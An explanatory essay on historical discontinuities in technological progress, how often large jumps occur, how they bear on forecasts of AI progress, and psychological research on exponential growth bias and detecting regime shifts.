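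There is less evidence about the Pyramid of Djoser. It was a king's tomb, so unusual effort could plausibly explain the jump, but building in stone on such a scale was also new. Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and the last was 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The earlier record is also doubtful. The 13-metre structure in the data was a platform that supported a temple, and the temple seems to have been about as tall as the platform. If we double the earlier record to 26 metres and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged, the pyramid's lead falls from 8,500 years to about 1,800. The pyramid would still be far ahead of its trend.

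### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship *Great Eastern* with John Scott Russell, intending it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. At its launch in 1858 it was 692 feet long and displaced 32,160 tons, about five times as much as the Royal Navy's largest ship of 1855.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) measures a jump of 407 years in displacement, the weight of the ship. The jump is almost the same in tonnage, which here means "builder's old measurement", an estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. The jump is therefore probably not just a quirk of the older measure.

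Iron is part of the explanation, because it allowed shipbuilders to make much larger ships. The Navy's longest wooden warships, the *Mersey* and the *Orlando*, were about 335 feet long, and the strain opened gaps in their hulls. Brunel used iron throughout the *Great Eastern*, which had a double hull and watertight compartments. The Navy's own iron-hulled *Warrior*, launched in 1860, was 77 years ahead of the trend in naval tonnage. But nobody else built a ship nearly as large as Brunel's.

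The *Great Eastern* looks less surprising as the third in a series of Brunel's ships. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists his *Great Western* of 1838 at 1,340 gross tons, his *Great Britain* of 1845 at 3,270 and the *Great Eastern*, completed in 1860, at 18,915. Tonnage grew about 14% a year between the first two ships and 12% a year between the second and third. Two earlier ships are very little evidence of a trend, but Brunel seems to have increased the size of his ships at much the same rate throughout.

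The hyperbola on which the *Great Eastern*'s jump almost disappears comes from the Navy's record ships. AI Impacts found that their tonnage *T* in year *t* fits this curve well, where *c* and *d* are constants:

*T* = (1 / (*ct* + *d*))^(1/3)

On this curve, 1/*T*³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when *T* becomes infinite. Tonnage doubles each time the years remaining until that date shrink to an eighth. The *Great Eastern* had about six times the tonnage of the largest naval ship of 1855, and the curve reaches that tonnage only about three weeks before that date. The ship therefore came 11 years early by tonnage, and 13 years early by the equivalent calculation for displacement.

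The *Great Eastern* was still an exceptional ship despite these smaller figures. The tonnage curve puts no limit on a ship's size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years ahead of it. The curve also failed as a forecast. No other ship was longer until the *Oceanic* in 1899, had a greater gross tonnage until the *Celtic* in 1901, or carried more passengers until 1913. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* compares ships by length and puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead, which is roughly how long other builders took to catch up.

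Grace wonders whether the pressures that drove the rest of the trend in ship size also pushed Brunel to build a ship as large as the *Great Eastern*, or whether he knew of the trend at all. Ships must have reached some limit on their growth soon afterwards, and one limit for the *Great Eastern* was the number of customers.

The long eastern routes that Brunel designed the Great Eastern for never had enough traffic to use it. Its owners put it on the Atlantic instead, where it could not compete with faster ships, and they never filled its cargo holds. Its first American venture earned $120,000, when the company had hoped for $700,000. After $72,000 of overheads, the remaining $48,000 would have covered less than ten days of the company's interest payments.

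The ship's size also made its accidents more expensive. An explosion soon after it first went to sea killed six people and threw a funnel into the air. Later it struck a rock that tore a hole 83 feet long and 9 feet wide in its outer hull, and no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair. The owners sold it in 1864, and the company that bought it used it until 1874 to lay telegraph cables, including the one that connected Britain and North America in 1866.

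Grace doubts that one of these jumps caused the other. She has not heard that Brunel built the *Great Eastern* to lay cables, and other ships laid the 1858 cable. AI Impacts attributes the ship's size to a mixture of new technology and poor financial decisions. Its size record lasted for decades partly because it was a bad investment, which gave other companies little reason to copy it.

### Famous inventions with no clear jump

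The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were large jumps with little lasting effect on most people's lives. Some much more important inventions are not among the ten. The atomic bomb was both important and a large jump. Grace has the impression that an invention's importance is loosely related to its chance of causing a jump, though she has not checked this systematically.

An invention's jump in progress and its main social effects can come decades apart. Alcock and Brown set their record in 1919, but Air & Space magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates the start of mass air travel across the ocean to 1945. By 1950, 312,000 passengers a year were crossing by air. Mass travel requires safe, affordable aircraft in large numbers, not just one successful flight.

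AI Impacts looked at penicillin's effect on syphilis, one of the main diseases it was used to treat, and found no jump of more than ten years in American deaths or cases. Deaths fell rapidly around the time penicillin was introduced, but the fastest drop seems to have begun slightly before the drug could have been in wide use.

Before penicillin, doctors already had an effective drug for syphilis, which they had nicknamed the "magic bullet". Grace found that penicillin was not much better at curing patients who completed their treatment, but it was much less unpleasant, so patients were more likely to complete it. A measure of the total burden of treatment, including side effects, might show a larger improvement, but no data are readily available. Treatment was also already improving fast. Not long before, doctors had commonly used mercury, and some had deliberately given patients malaria.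 Penicillin could still have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections.

The best estimate, though uncertain, is that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend. Two obscure machines, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years each. AI Impacts has little confidence in those two figures, because they may only reflect how little anyone knows about earlier gins.

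Other evidence also makes Whitney's machine look less like a sudden break. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast and continued on about the same path afterwards. People kept using other kinds of gin for at least sixty years. Whitney's gin may have noticeably lowered the cost of cleaned cotton, but the researchers doubt that this was a large jump either.

The printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg developed in Europe around 1450, is harder to judge because the data give only one figure per century. Western Europe produced about 2.75 million books in the fourteenth century and 17.6 million in the fifteenth. The fifteenth-century total was about 180 years ahead of the trend. But the same method gives a 162-year jump for the ninth century and a 135-year jump for the twelfth, long before Gutenberg. With data this sparse, ordinary variation can easily produce a jump of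 a hundred years.

Book prices are also inconclusive. They fell sharply in England after the press arrived, but they seem to have fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The clearest change was in how fast European book production grew. It had been doubling about every 104 years, and after the press it doubled about every 43.

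## How common are such jumps, and what follows them?

AI Impacts found a jump of some kind in 20 of the 38 trends it studied. Twelve of the 38 (32%) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. These counts depend heavily on how strictly a jump is defined.

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
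| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
| Trends with more than one | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Ten events produced 14 large robust jumps because some events set records in more than one metric. The Pyramid of Djoser jumped ahead in three measures of height, the *Great Eastern* in two measures of ship size, and the first non-stop Atlantic flight in the speed of both passengers and weapons.

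Jumps were also concentrated in some trends. The average was 2.3 per trend, but 18 trends had none and the other 20 averaged more than four. Only two trends had more than one large robust jump, and both were for speed across the Atlantic.

According to Grace, large robust jumps made up on average only 1.4% of the new records in a trend but 14% of its total progress. An average trend with 70 new records would therefore have one such jump, which would account for about a seventh of its progress. In the trends that had a large robust jump, such jumps made up on average 4.9% of new records and 38% of progress.

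Large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which gives a trend roughly a 10% chance of one in a century. The researchers averaged the rates of individual trends, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 900 years. The average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but pooling the years gives one jump in 1,000 years, or 0.1% a year. AI Impacts also gives a pooled rate of about 0.02% a year, but thousands of years of poor ancient data lower that figure.

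For a fast-improving technology, the share of progress that came from jumps is probably a better guide than the yearly rate of jumps, because most of the years in the data belong to periods when records hardly moved. A metric that now improves as much in ten years as it once did in five hundred may have far more chances to jump in those ten years than the yearly rate implies.

### Why 32% is at best an upper bound

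The researchers favoured trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a random set would presumably contain fewer. Grace therefore treats the 32% as at best an upper bound on the chance that a trend has a large robust jump somewhere in a stretch of its history. The chance of a jump at a particular moment, such as when a technology reaches a certain milestone, is much lower.

The 38 trends also overlap, so they are not 38 independent pieces of evidence. Four of them measure the height of structures in slightly different ways, and the records for carrying passengers and weapons across the Atlantic were the same until the first intercontinental missile. But removing the overlap does not necessarily lower the figure. The 38 trends come from 21 case studies, and nine of these, or 43%, contain a large robust jump.

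Sparse data can create false jumps or hide real ones. The researchers also examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times. The 32% is therefore not a strict limit even for these metrics, though the deliberate search for jumps probably affected the figure more than the gaps in the data did.

An earlier count, quoted in *AI Impacts historic trends in technological progress*, had 68 jumps, 37 of them large, in 17 trends. The later count has 20 more jumps, but only two more large ones.

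Grace concluded that jumps, especially large ones, were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". At first, few people suggested promising cases, and many of those turned out not to be jumps, which she took as a sign that jumps were rare. Later the group received better suggestions and found jumps where it was not especially looking for them. She now thinks the early search was not very effective. More systematic methods also turned up many jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph, and she is less sure how much those matter.

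### Where jumps cluster

Most of the jumps were in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable qualities that are not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure, such as how well a medical treatment works, is closer to that purpose. The researchers also separated products from technical measures, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator, and from measures of whole industries or societies.

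| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. All five jumps in the last row come from the sparse data on book production in Western Europe.

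A measure of overall value may be smoother than a measure of one feature because it combines many features. Suppose a product's value is four qualities multiplied together, and each normally improves by 2% a year. If one quality suddenly doubles, it makes 35 years of progress in one year, which puts it 34 years ahead of its trend. The other three improve as usual, so overall value is only about 8.5 years ahead of its trend, too little to count as a jump. The lead is even smaller if engineers make the other qualities worse to achieve the doubling, as the builders of the Paris Gun did.

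The data are consistent with this argument but only weakly support it. Only three of the 38 trends measured value after costs. None of the three had a jump, but they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could have missed some. Product features are easy to measure, so they are easier to suggest as trends to study, and jumps in them are easier to find.

Grace also had the intuition that narrow metrics should be jumpier than broad ones. The speed of one make of car might rise in large steps while the speed of the fastest vehicle of any kind rises smoothly. But a broad metric can suddenly start rising faster when a narrow one overtakes it. For example, if rockets climb higher every year but are still below the altitude record held by other machines, the record starts rising at the rockets' faster pace once they pass it.

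Most jumps came after 1800, perhaps because progress sped up or because the data are better for that period. They do not seem to have become more frequent since then. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps had happened by 1960.

Jumps were also more common in trends with an inconsistent shape. In ten trends, the past records sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential to the researchers, and all ten had jumps. Only about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape did. We would expect some of this difference even if irregular trends were no more prone to jumps, because they are harder to extrapolate correctly.

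### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere warned that his work on the *Great Eastern* provided little evidence about how common jumps are, since someone had told him about the ship because it was surprising. He suggested going through a general list of technologies instead.

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, did this with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The list's editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps when they wrote it. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity and how big it was. He thought 19 of the technologies had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the actual or possible discontinuities as "big", which is 24% of the list:

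- aviation, rockets and spaceflight
- nuclear weapons and radar
- printing, radio and transistors
- petroleum, aluminium and cars
- the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA

Sempere did not calculate years of progress, and his reasons for choosing technologies varied. He chose aviation because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", and petroleum because its use took off around 1850. For cars, he pointed to Henry Ford's faster production. Skipping the calculation let him include technologies without good data, but it also means that his "big" differs from AI Impacts' "large". He suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many discontinuities, and suggested pooling many people's judgments.

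To compare his results with those of AI Impacts, Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 big discontinuities would be large and robust. That gives four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. He thought AI Impacts' standard of robustness was too strict, because it excludes changes that probably happened but left poor data. His main example was the fall in book prices after the printing press.

He also estimated how often big discontinuities happen. Counting from each technology's first mention, the average wait for one is 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. But that includes long periods when technology changed very little. Counting from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and leaving out printing, the waits range from 13 to 163 years and average 88. This implies roughly 1% a year, but only for technologies that have a big discontinuity at some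 point. Multiplying this by his 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust one gives about 0.1% a year.

That matches AI Impacts' yearly rate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere's figure depends on his guess of one third and on the choice of 1750. He also acknowledged that an average wait does not convert directly into a yearly chance. For example, a technology might need a minimum time to mature, or be most likely to jump while its inventor is still alive.

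### Objections to the survey

One reader objected that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless, because with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, anyone can find a graph on which a change looks smooth. The reader suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. Progress in large ships, for instance, may have looked sudden to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not used such graphs to dismiss sudden changes. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it because progress was so fast, and it did affect Germany's decisions once German submarines became much less effective. If he had wrongly dismissed some cases as continuous, his 24% would be too low.

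A researcher from the AI Impacts project pointed out that the two studies measured different things. AI Impacts had looked at promising candidates and counted how many were large and robust, while Sempere had looked at technologies in general and counted how many were promising candidates. Eight technologies appeared in both studies. Sempere had rated seven of them big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven, or about 43%. If that share held for all of Sempere's big cases, about 10% of his 50 technologies would have a large robust jump. This is close to Sempere's own estimate, though seven cases are far too few to confirm it.

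Sempere suspected that broad fields would have more discontinuities than narrow ones because they contain more technologies. Robotics, for example, has many more branches in which a jump might occur than condoms do. When he divided his list into broad and narrow fields, he found big discontinuities in 24% of each group. Medium ones were more common in the broad fields, at 29% compared with 10% in the narrow ones.

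Sempere later brought up his 24% in a debate about AI. One critic accepted it as a reasonable estimate of how many fields have a big discontinuity at some point in their history, but disputed several of the cases. A sudden rise in petroleum use, for example, is what happens whenever people switch to a better product, and does not show that heating or travel suddenly improved. Another critic questioned Sempere's example of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, because the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after its invention in 1959.

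### Which past technologies should AI be compared with?

The base rate of past jumps is only useful for predicting AI progress if AI resembles the technologies used to calculate it. Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts, expects future progress to resemble past progress in the same field and in technology generally, which has been gradual on most measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AGI belongs in a much smaller group with natural selection and human beings.

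Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that if about one technology in 20 has had a sudden, large effect, he would start with a 5% chance for the next one and adjust it as he learned the details. Learning that a bomb uses entirely new physics should raise that chance a lot, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same discussion, thought the general record became almost irrelevant once people knew what they were building. He argued that someone in a bookshop has no reason to worry that it has no books just because most shops don't sell them.

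Richard Ngo, another participant, argued that the record can be useful even if bridges and minds have nothing in common, because it contains evidence about people as well as machines. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need them than by one that does. And if people usually exaggerate how much new technologies differ from old ones, they may be doing the same with AI.

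Unlike forecasters, researchers who compile these records usually know which metrics turned out to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year, although nobody can measure it directly. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year the AI goes from an IQ of 5 to 15, but it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. Once researchers later find the right metric, the whole history looks smooth. Progress can therefore surprise people often even if jumps are rare on well-chosen metrics.

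### Jumps and faster progress

A jump may be the start of a faster trend. Grace found that the rate of progress changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Of the 18 trends without a jump, at most one had a sharp change. If the relationship is real, she wrote, someone who sees a jump should consider further fast progress much more likely.

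Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it. She had counted the changes "at a glance" and said her numbers might be slightly wrong. Many of the 88 jumps had no lasting change after them, so the counts don't show that 14 out of 15 jumps lead to faster progress. They also don't show how long the faster progress lasted. The burst of pyramid-building that began with Djoser's pyramid, for example, was over in about a century.

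The method of measurement also creates some of the link, because a lasting change of rate can look like a jump when records are far apart. Suppose progress on a linear trend becomes *k* times as fast, and the next record comes *T* years later. By then the metric has made *kT* years of progress at the old rate, so:

jump = *kT* − *T* = (*k* − 1)*T*

If progress becomes ten times as fast and the next record comes two years later, the formula gives a jump of 18 years, even if the metric rose smoothly throughout.

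Some of the accelerations lasted too long to be only the effect of a single unusual record. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. The acceleration began around the time of the argon flash, a lamp powered by explosives. AI Impacts measured the flash as a jump of roughly 1,000 years, though not a robust one. Most of the later progress came from lasers.

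Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes a similar pattern in a different set of cases. He looked at technologies that brought important new abilities, whether or not they had caused a jump, and left out most record ships and buildings because they often depended more on someone's wish to build big than on new methods. Progress often sped up after such an advance:

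| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speed across the Atlantic | Doubled in about 300 years under sail | Doubled in about 50 years with steam, then twice in under 40 years with aircraft |
| Telecommunications (capacity × distance) | Doubled every 6 years | Doubled every 2 years with optical fibre |
| Explosive energy by weight | Rose 20% in the century before 1945 | Rose 1,000-fold from the first atomic bomb to 1960 |
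| Brightest artificial light | Doubled about every 10 years, 1800–1945 | Doubled every 6 months for over 15 years after the laser |

Progress can speed up without a jump, as it did with optical fibre, since AI Impacts found no jump in telecommunications. Computer hardware is a counterexample to the pattern, because its progress stayed remarkably smooth through several changes of technology.

Korzekwa's explanation is that the first version of a technology leaves many easy improvements for others to make, and that people learn faster once they have a working example. The first versions he studied were usually terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. The atomic bomb was the clearest exception, because its materials were so scarce and a usable weapon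 was needed so urgently that its designers solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa was less sure why progress sometimes stays fast for many decades.

He also found that progress had often been speeding up before the famous advance, which helps explain why some celebrated inventions were not jumps. For example, the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, followed two other methods, one of which was more than twice as good as what came before it. The pattern could reflect the general acceleration of technology between about 1700 and 2000, when almost any advance would follow a period of unusually fast progress.

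Korzekwa had not tested these patterns statistically, and many of his cases came from the same search for jumps. He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of his four main patterns was mostly wrong. The fourth pattern is that experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody made it work. Few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to succeed. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb gave widely varying estimates of its power, and some expected it to fail completely.

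## Do people foresee acceleration and notice when a trend breaks?

Even experts often can't tell which invention will work. Psychologists have studied the simpler skills of extending a visible trend and noticing that the process behind the data has changed. People make systematic mistakes in both. They underestimate steady exponential growth, and when a trend might have broken, they react too little in some conditions and too much in others.

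### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies by a constant factor. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000, and most people would guess far less.

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to continue series and graphs of this kind by intuition, then fitted a formula to their answers. A series *y* = *e*^(*bx*) grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step. People's answers grew by a factor of roughly *e*^(*βb*), and *β* was typically below 0.2, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. In the example *b* is 1, so a person whose *β* is 0.2 multiplies by only 1.22 at each step and ends at about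 400, which is lower than the 613 they would get by extending a straight line through the last two numbers.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data points did not help. However, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors when shown falling series instead of rising ones, and about a quarter of those who worked with numbers answered correctly. For a technology, this would mean showing the falling price of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations that a dollar buys.

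This literature is about fifty years old, and not all of it is sound. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, warns that a seminal and increasingly cited study of how people extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed. But there is other evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but placed noisy exponential trends too low.

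People's predictions of exponential growth depend heavily on how the numbers are presented. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even then, their predictions were far too low on an ordinary scale, especially for later stages of the epidemic. They were much closer on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

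Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) also strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even though they were paid for good answers. The paper distinguishes errors of understanding from errors of arithmetic, and a pocket calculator can fix only the arithmetic.

Someone with this bias can be surprised repeatedly by a trend that has not changed. Suppose a metric doubles every two years and has just risen from 50 to 100. A person who expects it to keep gaining 50 every two years will predict 350 in ten years, but it will reach 3,200. If that person makes a new forecast the same way every two years, every forecast will be too low, even though the metric never rises above its trend.

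### Debts, savings and a virus

People get plenty of practice with exponential growth from handling money, because interest compounds. At 7% a year, savings grow 15-fold in 40 years, but someone who ignored compounding would expect them to grow less than fourfold. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Stango and Zinman examined whether households that make larger errors of this kind manage their money differently.

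The data came from American surveys in the 1970s and 1980s that asked people to estimate the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that total implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35% a year. This is higher than the 20% people might expect because the borrower pays the debt down every month and on average owes only a little over half of it.

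The more biased households borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans. They also used financial advice more and benefited more from it. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, add that these households had lower net worth and held less of their portfolios in shares, but did not have more long-term debt relative to income, as Stango and Zinman's theory had predicted. The comparison controls for many other differences between households, but it is still a correlation. Some unmeasured trait, such as a lack of interest in money, could produce both the wrong answers and the low savings.

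An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when known US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days.

Lammers and colleagues first asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so people underestimated the growth by about 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The researchers connect this difference with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but they did not test that explanation.

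They then tried to correct the error. Some participants read a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. Their guesses about the past week curved upwards more than those of people who had not read it. In another study, everybody learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, and had to predict the number 15 days ahead. Cases would double five times in that period, so the correct answer was 32 times the current number. One group worked towards the answer in five three-day steps, and their final predictions were 173% higher than those of people who answered in one go.

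Both corrections also raised support for social distancing, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on people's estimates. If the corrections had not affected support, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Lammers and colleagues measured stated support, not whether people later stayed at home. They note that earlier attempts to reduce the bias through instruction had mostly failed, and suspect that people were more willing to learn this time because the threat was personal and constantly in the news.

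### Is it sensible to expect trends to flatten?

Trend damping is the tendency to make forecasts flatter than the trend in the data, too low when the trend is rising and too high when it is falling. It can affect forecasts of linear trends as well as exponential ones. If a metric has been gaining 10 units a year and stands at 100, a forecaster who damps the trend might predict 108, 115, 121, 126 and 130 for the next five years, although continuing the linear trend would give 150 in the fifth year.

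One explanation for this apparent mistake is that people start from the last value and don't move far enough from it. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend damping*, argue that it may instead be a sensible adaptation, since most real trends flatten. An epidemic, for example, slows as it runs out of people to infect. Some of the technological records described earlier also flattened, including bridge spans after the Brooklyn Bridge and superconducting temperatures after 1993. A forecaster who had damped those trends would have done better than one who had extended them in a straight line.

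The argument explains exponential growth bias less well. Lammers and colleagues asked their first group about cases that had already occurred, so expecting the epidemic to slow down later cannot explain why the guesses were too flat. And the interest on a loan does not taper off. Ciccione and colleagues' participants extended straight lines with little bias, which is also a reason to doubt that people flatten every trend they see.

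Even if damping is right on average, a person who always expects progress to slow will be most wrong about trends that keep going, such as the falling price of computing, and trends that speed up.

### How much should a surprise count?

A regime shift is a change in the process that produces the data, so that the old trend no longer predicts the new points. One surprising value is weak evidence of a regime shift if such shifts are rare, because ordinary bad luck, measurement error and chance produce surprises too. Bayes' rule gives the right balance. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

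new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the surprise is if the process has changed)

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the process has changed, and the next value is 30 times more likely if it has than if it hasn't. The odds of a change start at 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 30 gives 0.612, which is a probability of 0.612 / 1.612, or about 38%. A second, equally strong surprise raises the odds to 18.4 and the probability to about 95%.

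The 38% can be worked out by counting cases. Of 1,000 trends, 20 have changed and 980 have not. If 60% of the changed trends produce a surprise, that is 12 surprises. If only 2% of the unchanged trends do, that is nearly 20 more. Only 12 of the roughly 32 surprises, or 38%, therefore come from changed trends. That is too many to ignore a surprise, but too few to announce a new era because of one.

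The answer depends heavily on both starting numbers. With a prior of 0.1%, about the yearly rate at which AI Impacts found large robust jumps in a trend, the same surprises raise the probability of a change to 3% after the first, 47% after the second and 96% after the third. With the 2% prior but surprises only 1.5 times likelier after a change, it takes ten surprises in a row for the probability to pass 50%. The calculation also assumes the surprises are independent. If the same faulty instrument produced two strange readings, the second adds almost no evidence.

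### Red and blue balls

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, turned this problem into a game. A computer draws balls from an urn that contains mostly red ones. Before each draw, it has a fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. After every ball, the participant states the probability that the switch has happened.

The game varies in how much the urns differ and how likely a switch is. In some versions, one urn has 90% red balls and the other has 10%, so a blue ball is a clear signal of a switch. In others, the urns have 60% and 40%, so a blue ball is a noisy signal. The chance of a switch before each draw is 2% in a stable environment and up to 20% in an unstable one. Participants could see all these numbers on the screen throughout. The table gives the correct probability of a switch when the first two balls are both blue.

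| Share of red balls in the two urns | 2% chance of a switch per draw | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 7% | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 75% and 25% | 20% | 40% | 59% | 78% |
| 90% and 10% | 65% | 83% | 92% | 96% |

Someone who considered only the two blue balls, and answered 60% every time, would greatly overreact in the top left corner and greatly underreact in the bottom right. Massey and Wu predicted a milder version of this, which they call system neglect, where people pay too much attention to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. Their hypothesis is about relative differences, so it would still hold if people underreacted everywhere, as long as they did so most when signals were clear and the environment was unstable.

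The idea comes from earlier work by Griffin and Tversky on judgments about things that don't change. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. The probability that it favours heads then depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Four heads in five tosses give a difference of three and a probability of 93%, while 32 heads in 60 give a difference of four and a probability of 97%. The five tosses seem more convincing because people notice the striking proportion of heads and give too little weight to the size of the sample.

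In Massey and Wu's first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each played 18 rounds of ten draws and were paid for accuracy. They earned $11.62 on average, but perfect use of Bayes' rule would have earned them $14.23. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions. With the clearest signals and the least stable environment, the typical participant raised the probability by 11.6 percentage points after a blue ball instead of the correct 23.1. With the noisiest signals and the most stable environment, the rise was 2.2 points instead of 5.6.

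As predicted, the shortfall in points was much larger in the clear, unstable condition than in the noisy, stable one. But it was smaller as a share of the correct change, since people moved half as far as they should have in the clear, unstable condition and only about 40% as far in the noisy, stable one. These two conditions alone are therefore rather weak support for the hypothesis.

A model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers supports it better. Participants treated a blue ball as if it were about 2.1 times as likely after a switch when the true figure was 1.5, and 5.5 times as likely when the true figure was 9. They also took too little account of how often switches happened. The chance of a switch within ten draws was 18% in the most stable environment and 89% in the least stable, but participants behaved as if these chances were about 29% and 65%.

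Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern. If the correct answer is close to 100%, nearly every mistake is an underestimate, which looks like underreaction. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 students matched sequences whose correct final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones, with 60/40 urns and a 5% chance of a switch, give 41%. So does the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red with 80/20 urns and a 15% chance. People who made only random mistakes should do equally well on both. But 29 of the 32 students mostly showed the predicted pattern, reacting more when the balls suggested a switch than when the urn mix and the chance of a switch did.

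In the last study, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball. This time they overreacted overall, changing their prediction 42% more often than Bayes' rule required. So the same game can produce underreaction or overreaction, depending on whether people state a probability or make a choice. The differences between conditions again ran in the predicted direction. When students first predicted blue, the correct probability of a switch averaged 90% in the clear, unstable condition and 11% in the noisy, stable one.

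The ideal threshold is 50%, but the 90% figure makes the students look slower than they were. In that condition, a single blue ball can raise the correct probability from about 20% to about 70%, so even a perfect predictor would switch its prediction well above 50%. The 11% is harder to excuse, because those students were predicting blue when red was still much more likely.

### Do people learn to do better?

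In those experiments the urns and the chance of a switch differed in every round, so participants had little opportunity to learn any one system. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) repeated the game with 240 students. Each student played 20 rounds under a single set of conditions and was told after every round whether and when a switch had happened.

The pattern was slightly weaker than in 2005 but still clear. Li and colleagues made 48 comparisons between pairs of conditions, and 43 came out as system neglect predicts. Even in the last four rounds, after participants had practiced, 40 did. Participants earned $11.05 on average, well above the $8 they would have earned by answering 50% every time but below the $12.95 they would have earned by using Bayes' rule.

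Most of the learning took place where signals were clear. Li and colleagues explain this with a simple rule that approximates both the participants' behavior and Bayes' rule fairly well. Under this rule, a person adds a fixed amount to the probability after each blue ball and adjusts it by another fixed amount after each red one. The best amount to add is 5 percentage points in the noisiest, most stable condition and 58 in the clearest, least stable one. Participants began with amounts that were too similar across conditions and had to learn the right amount for each from the results.

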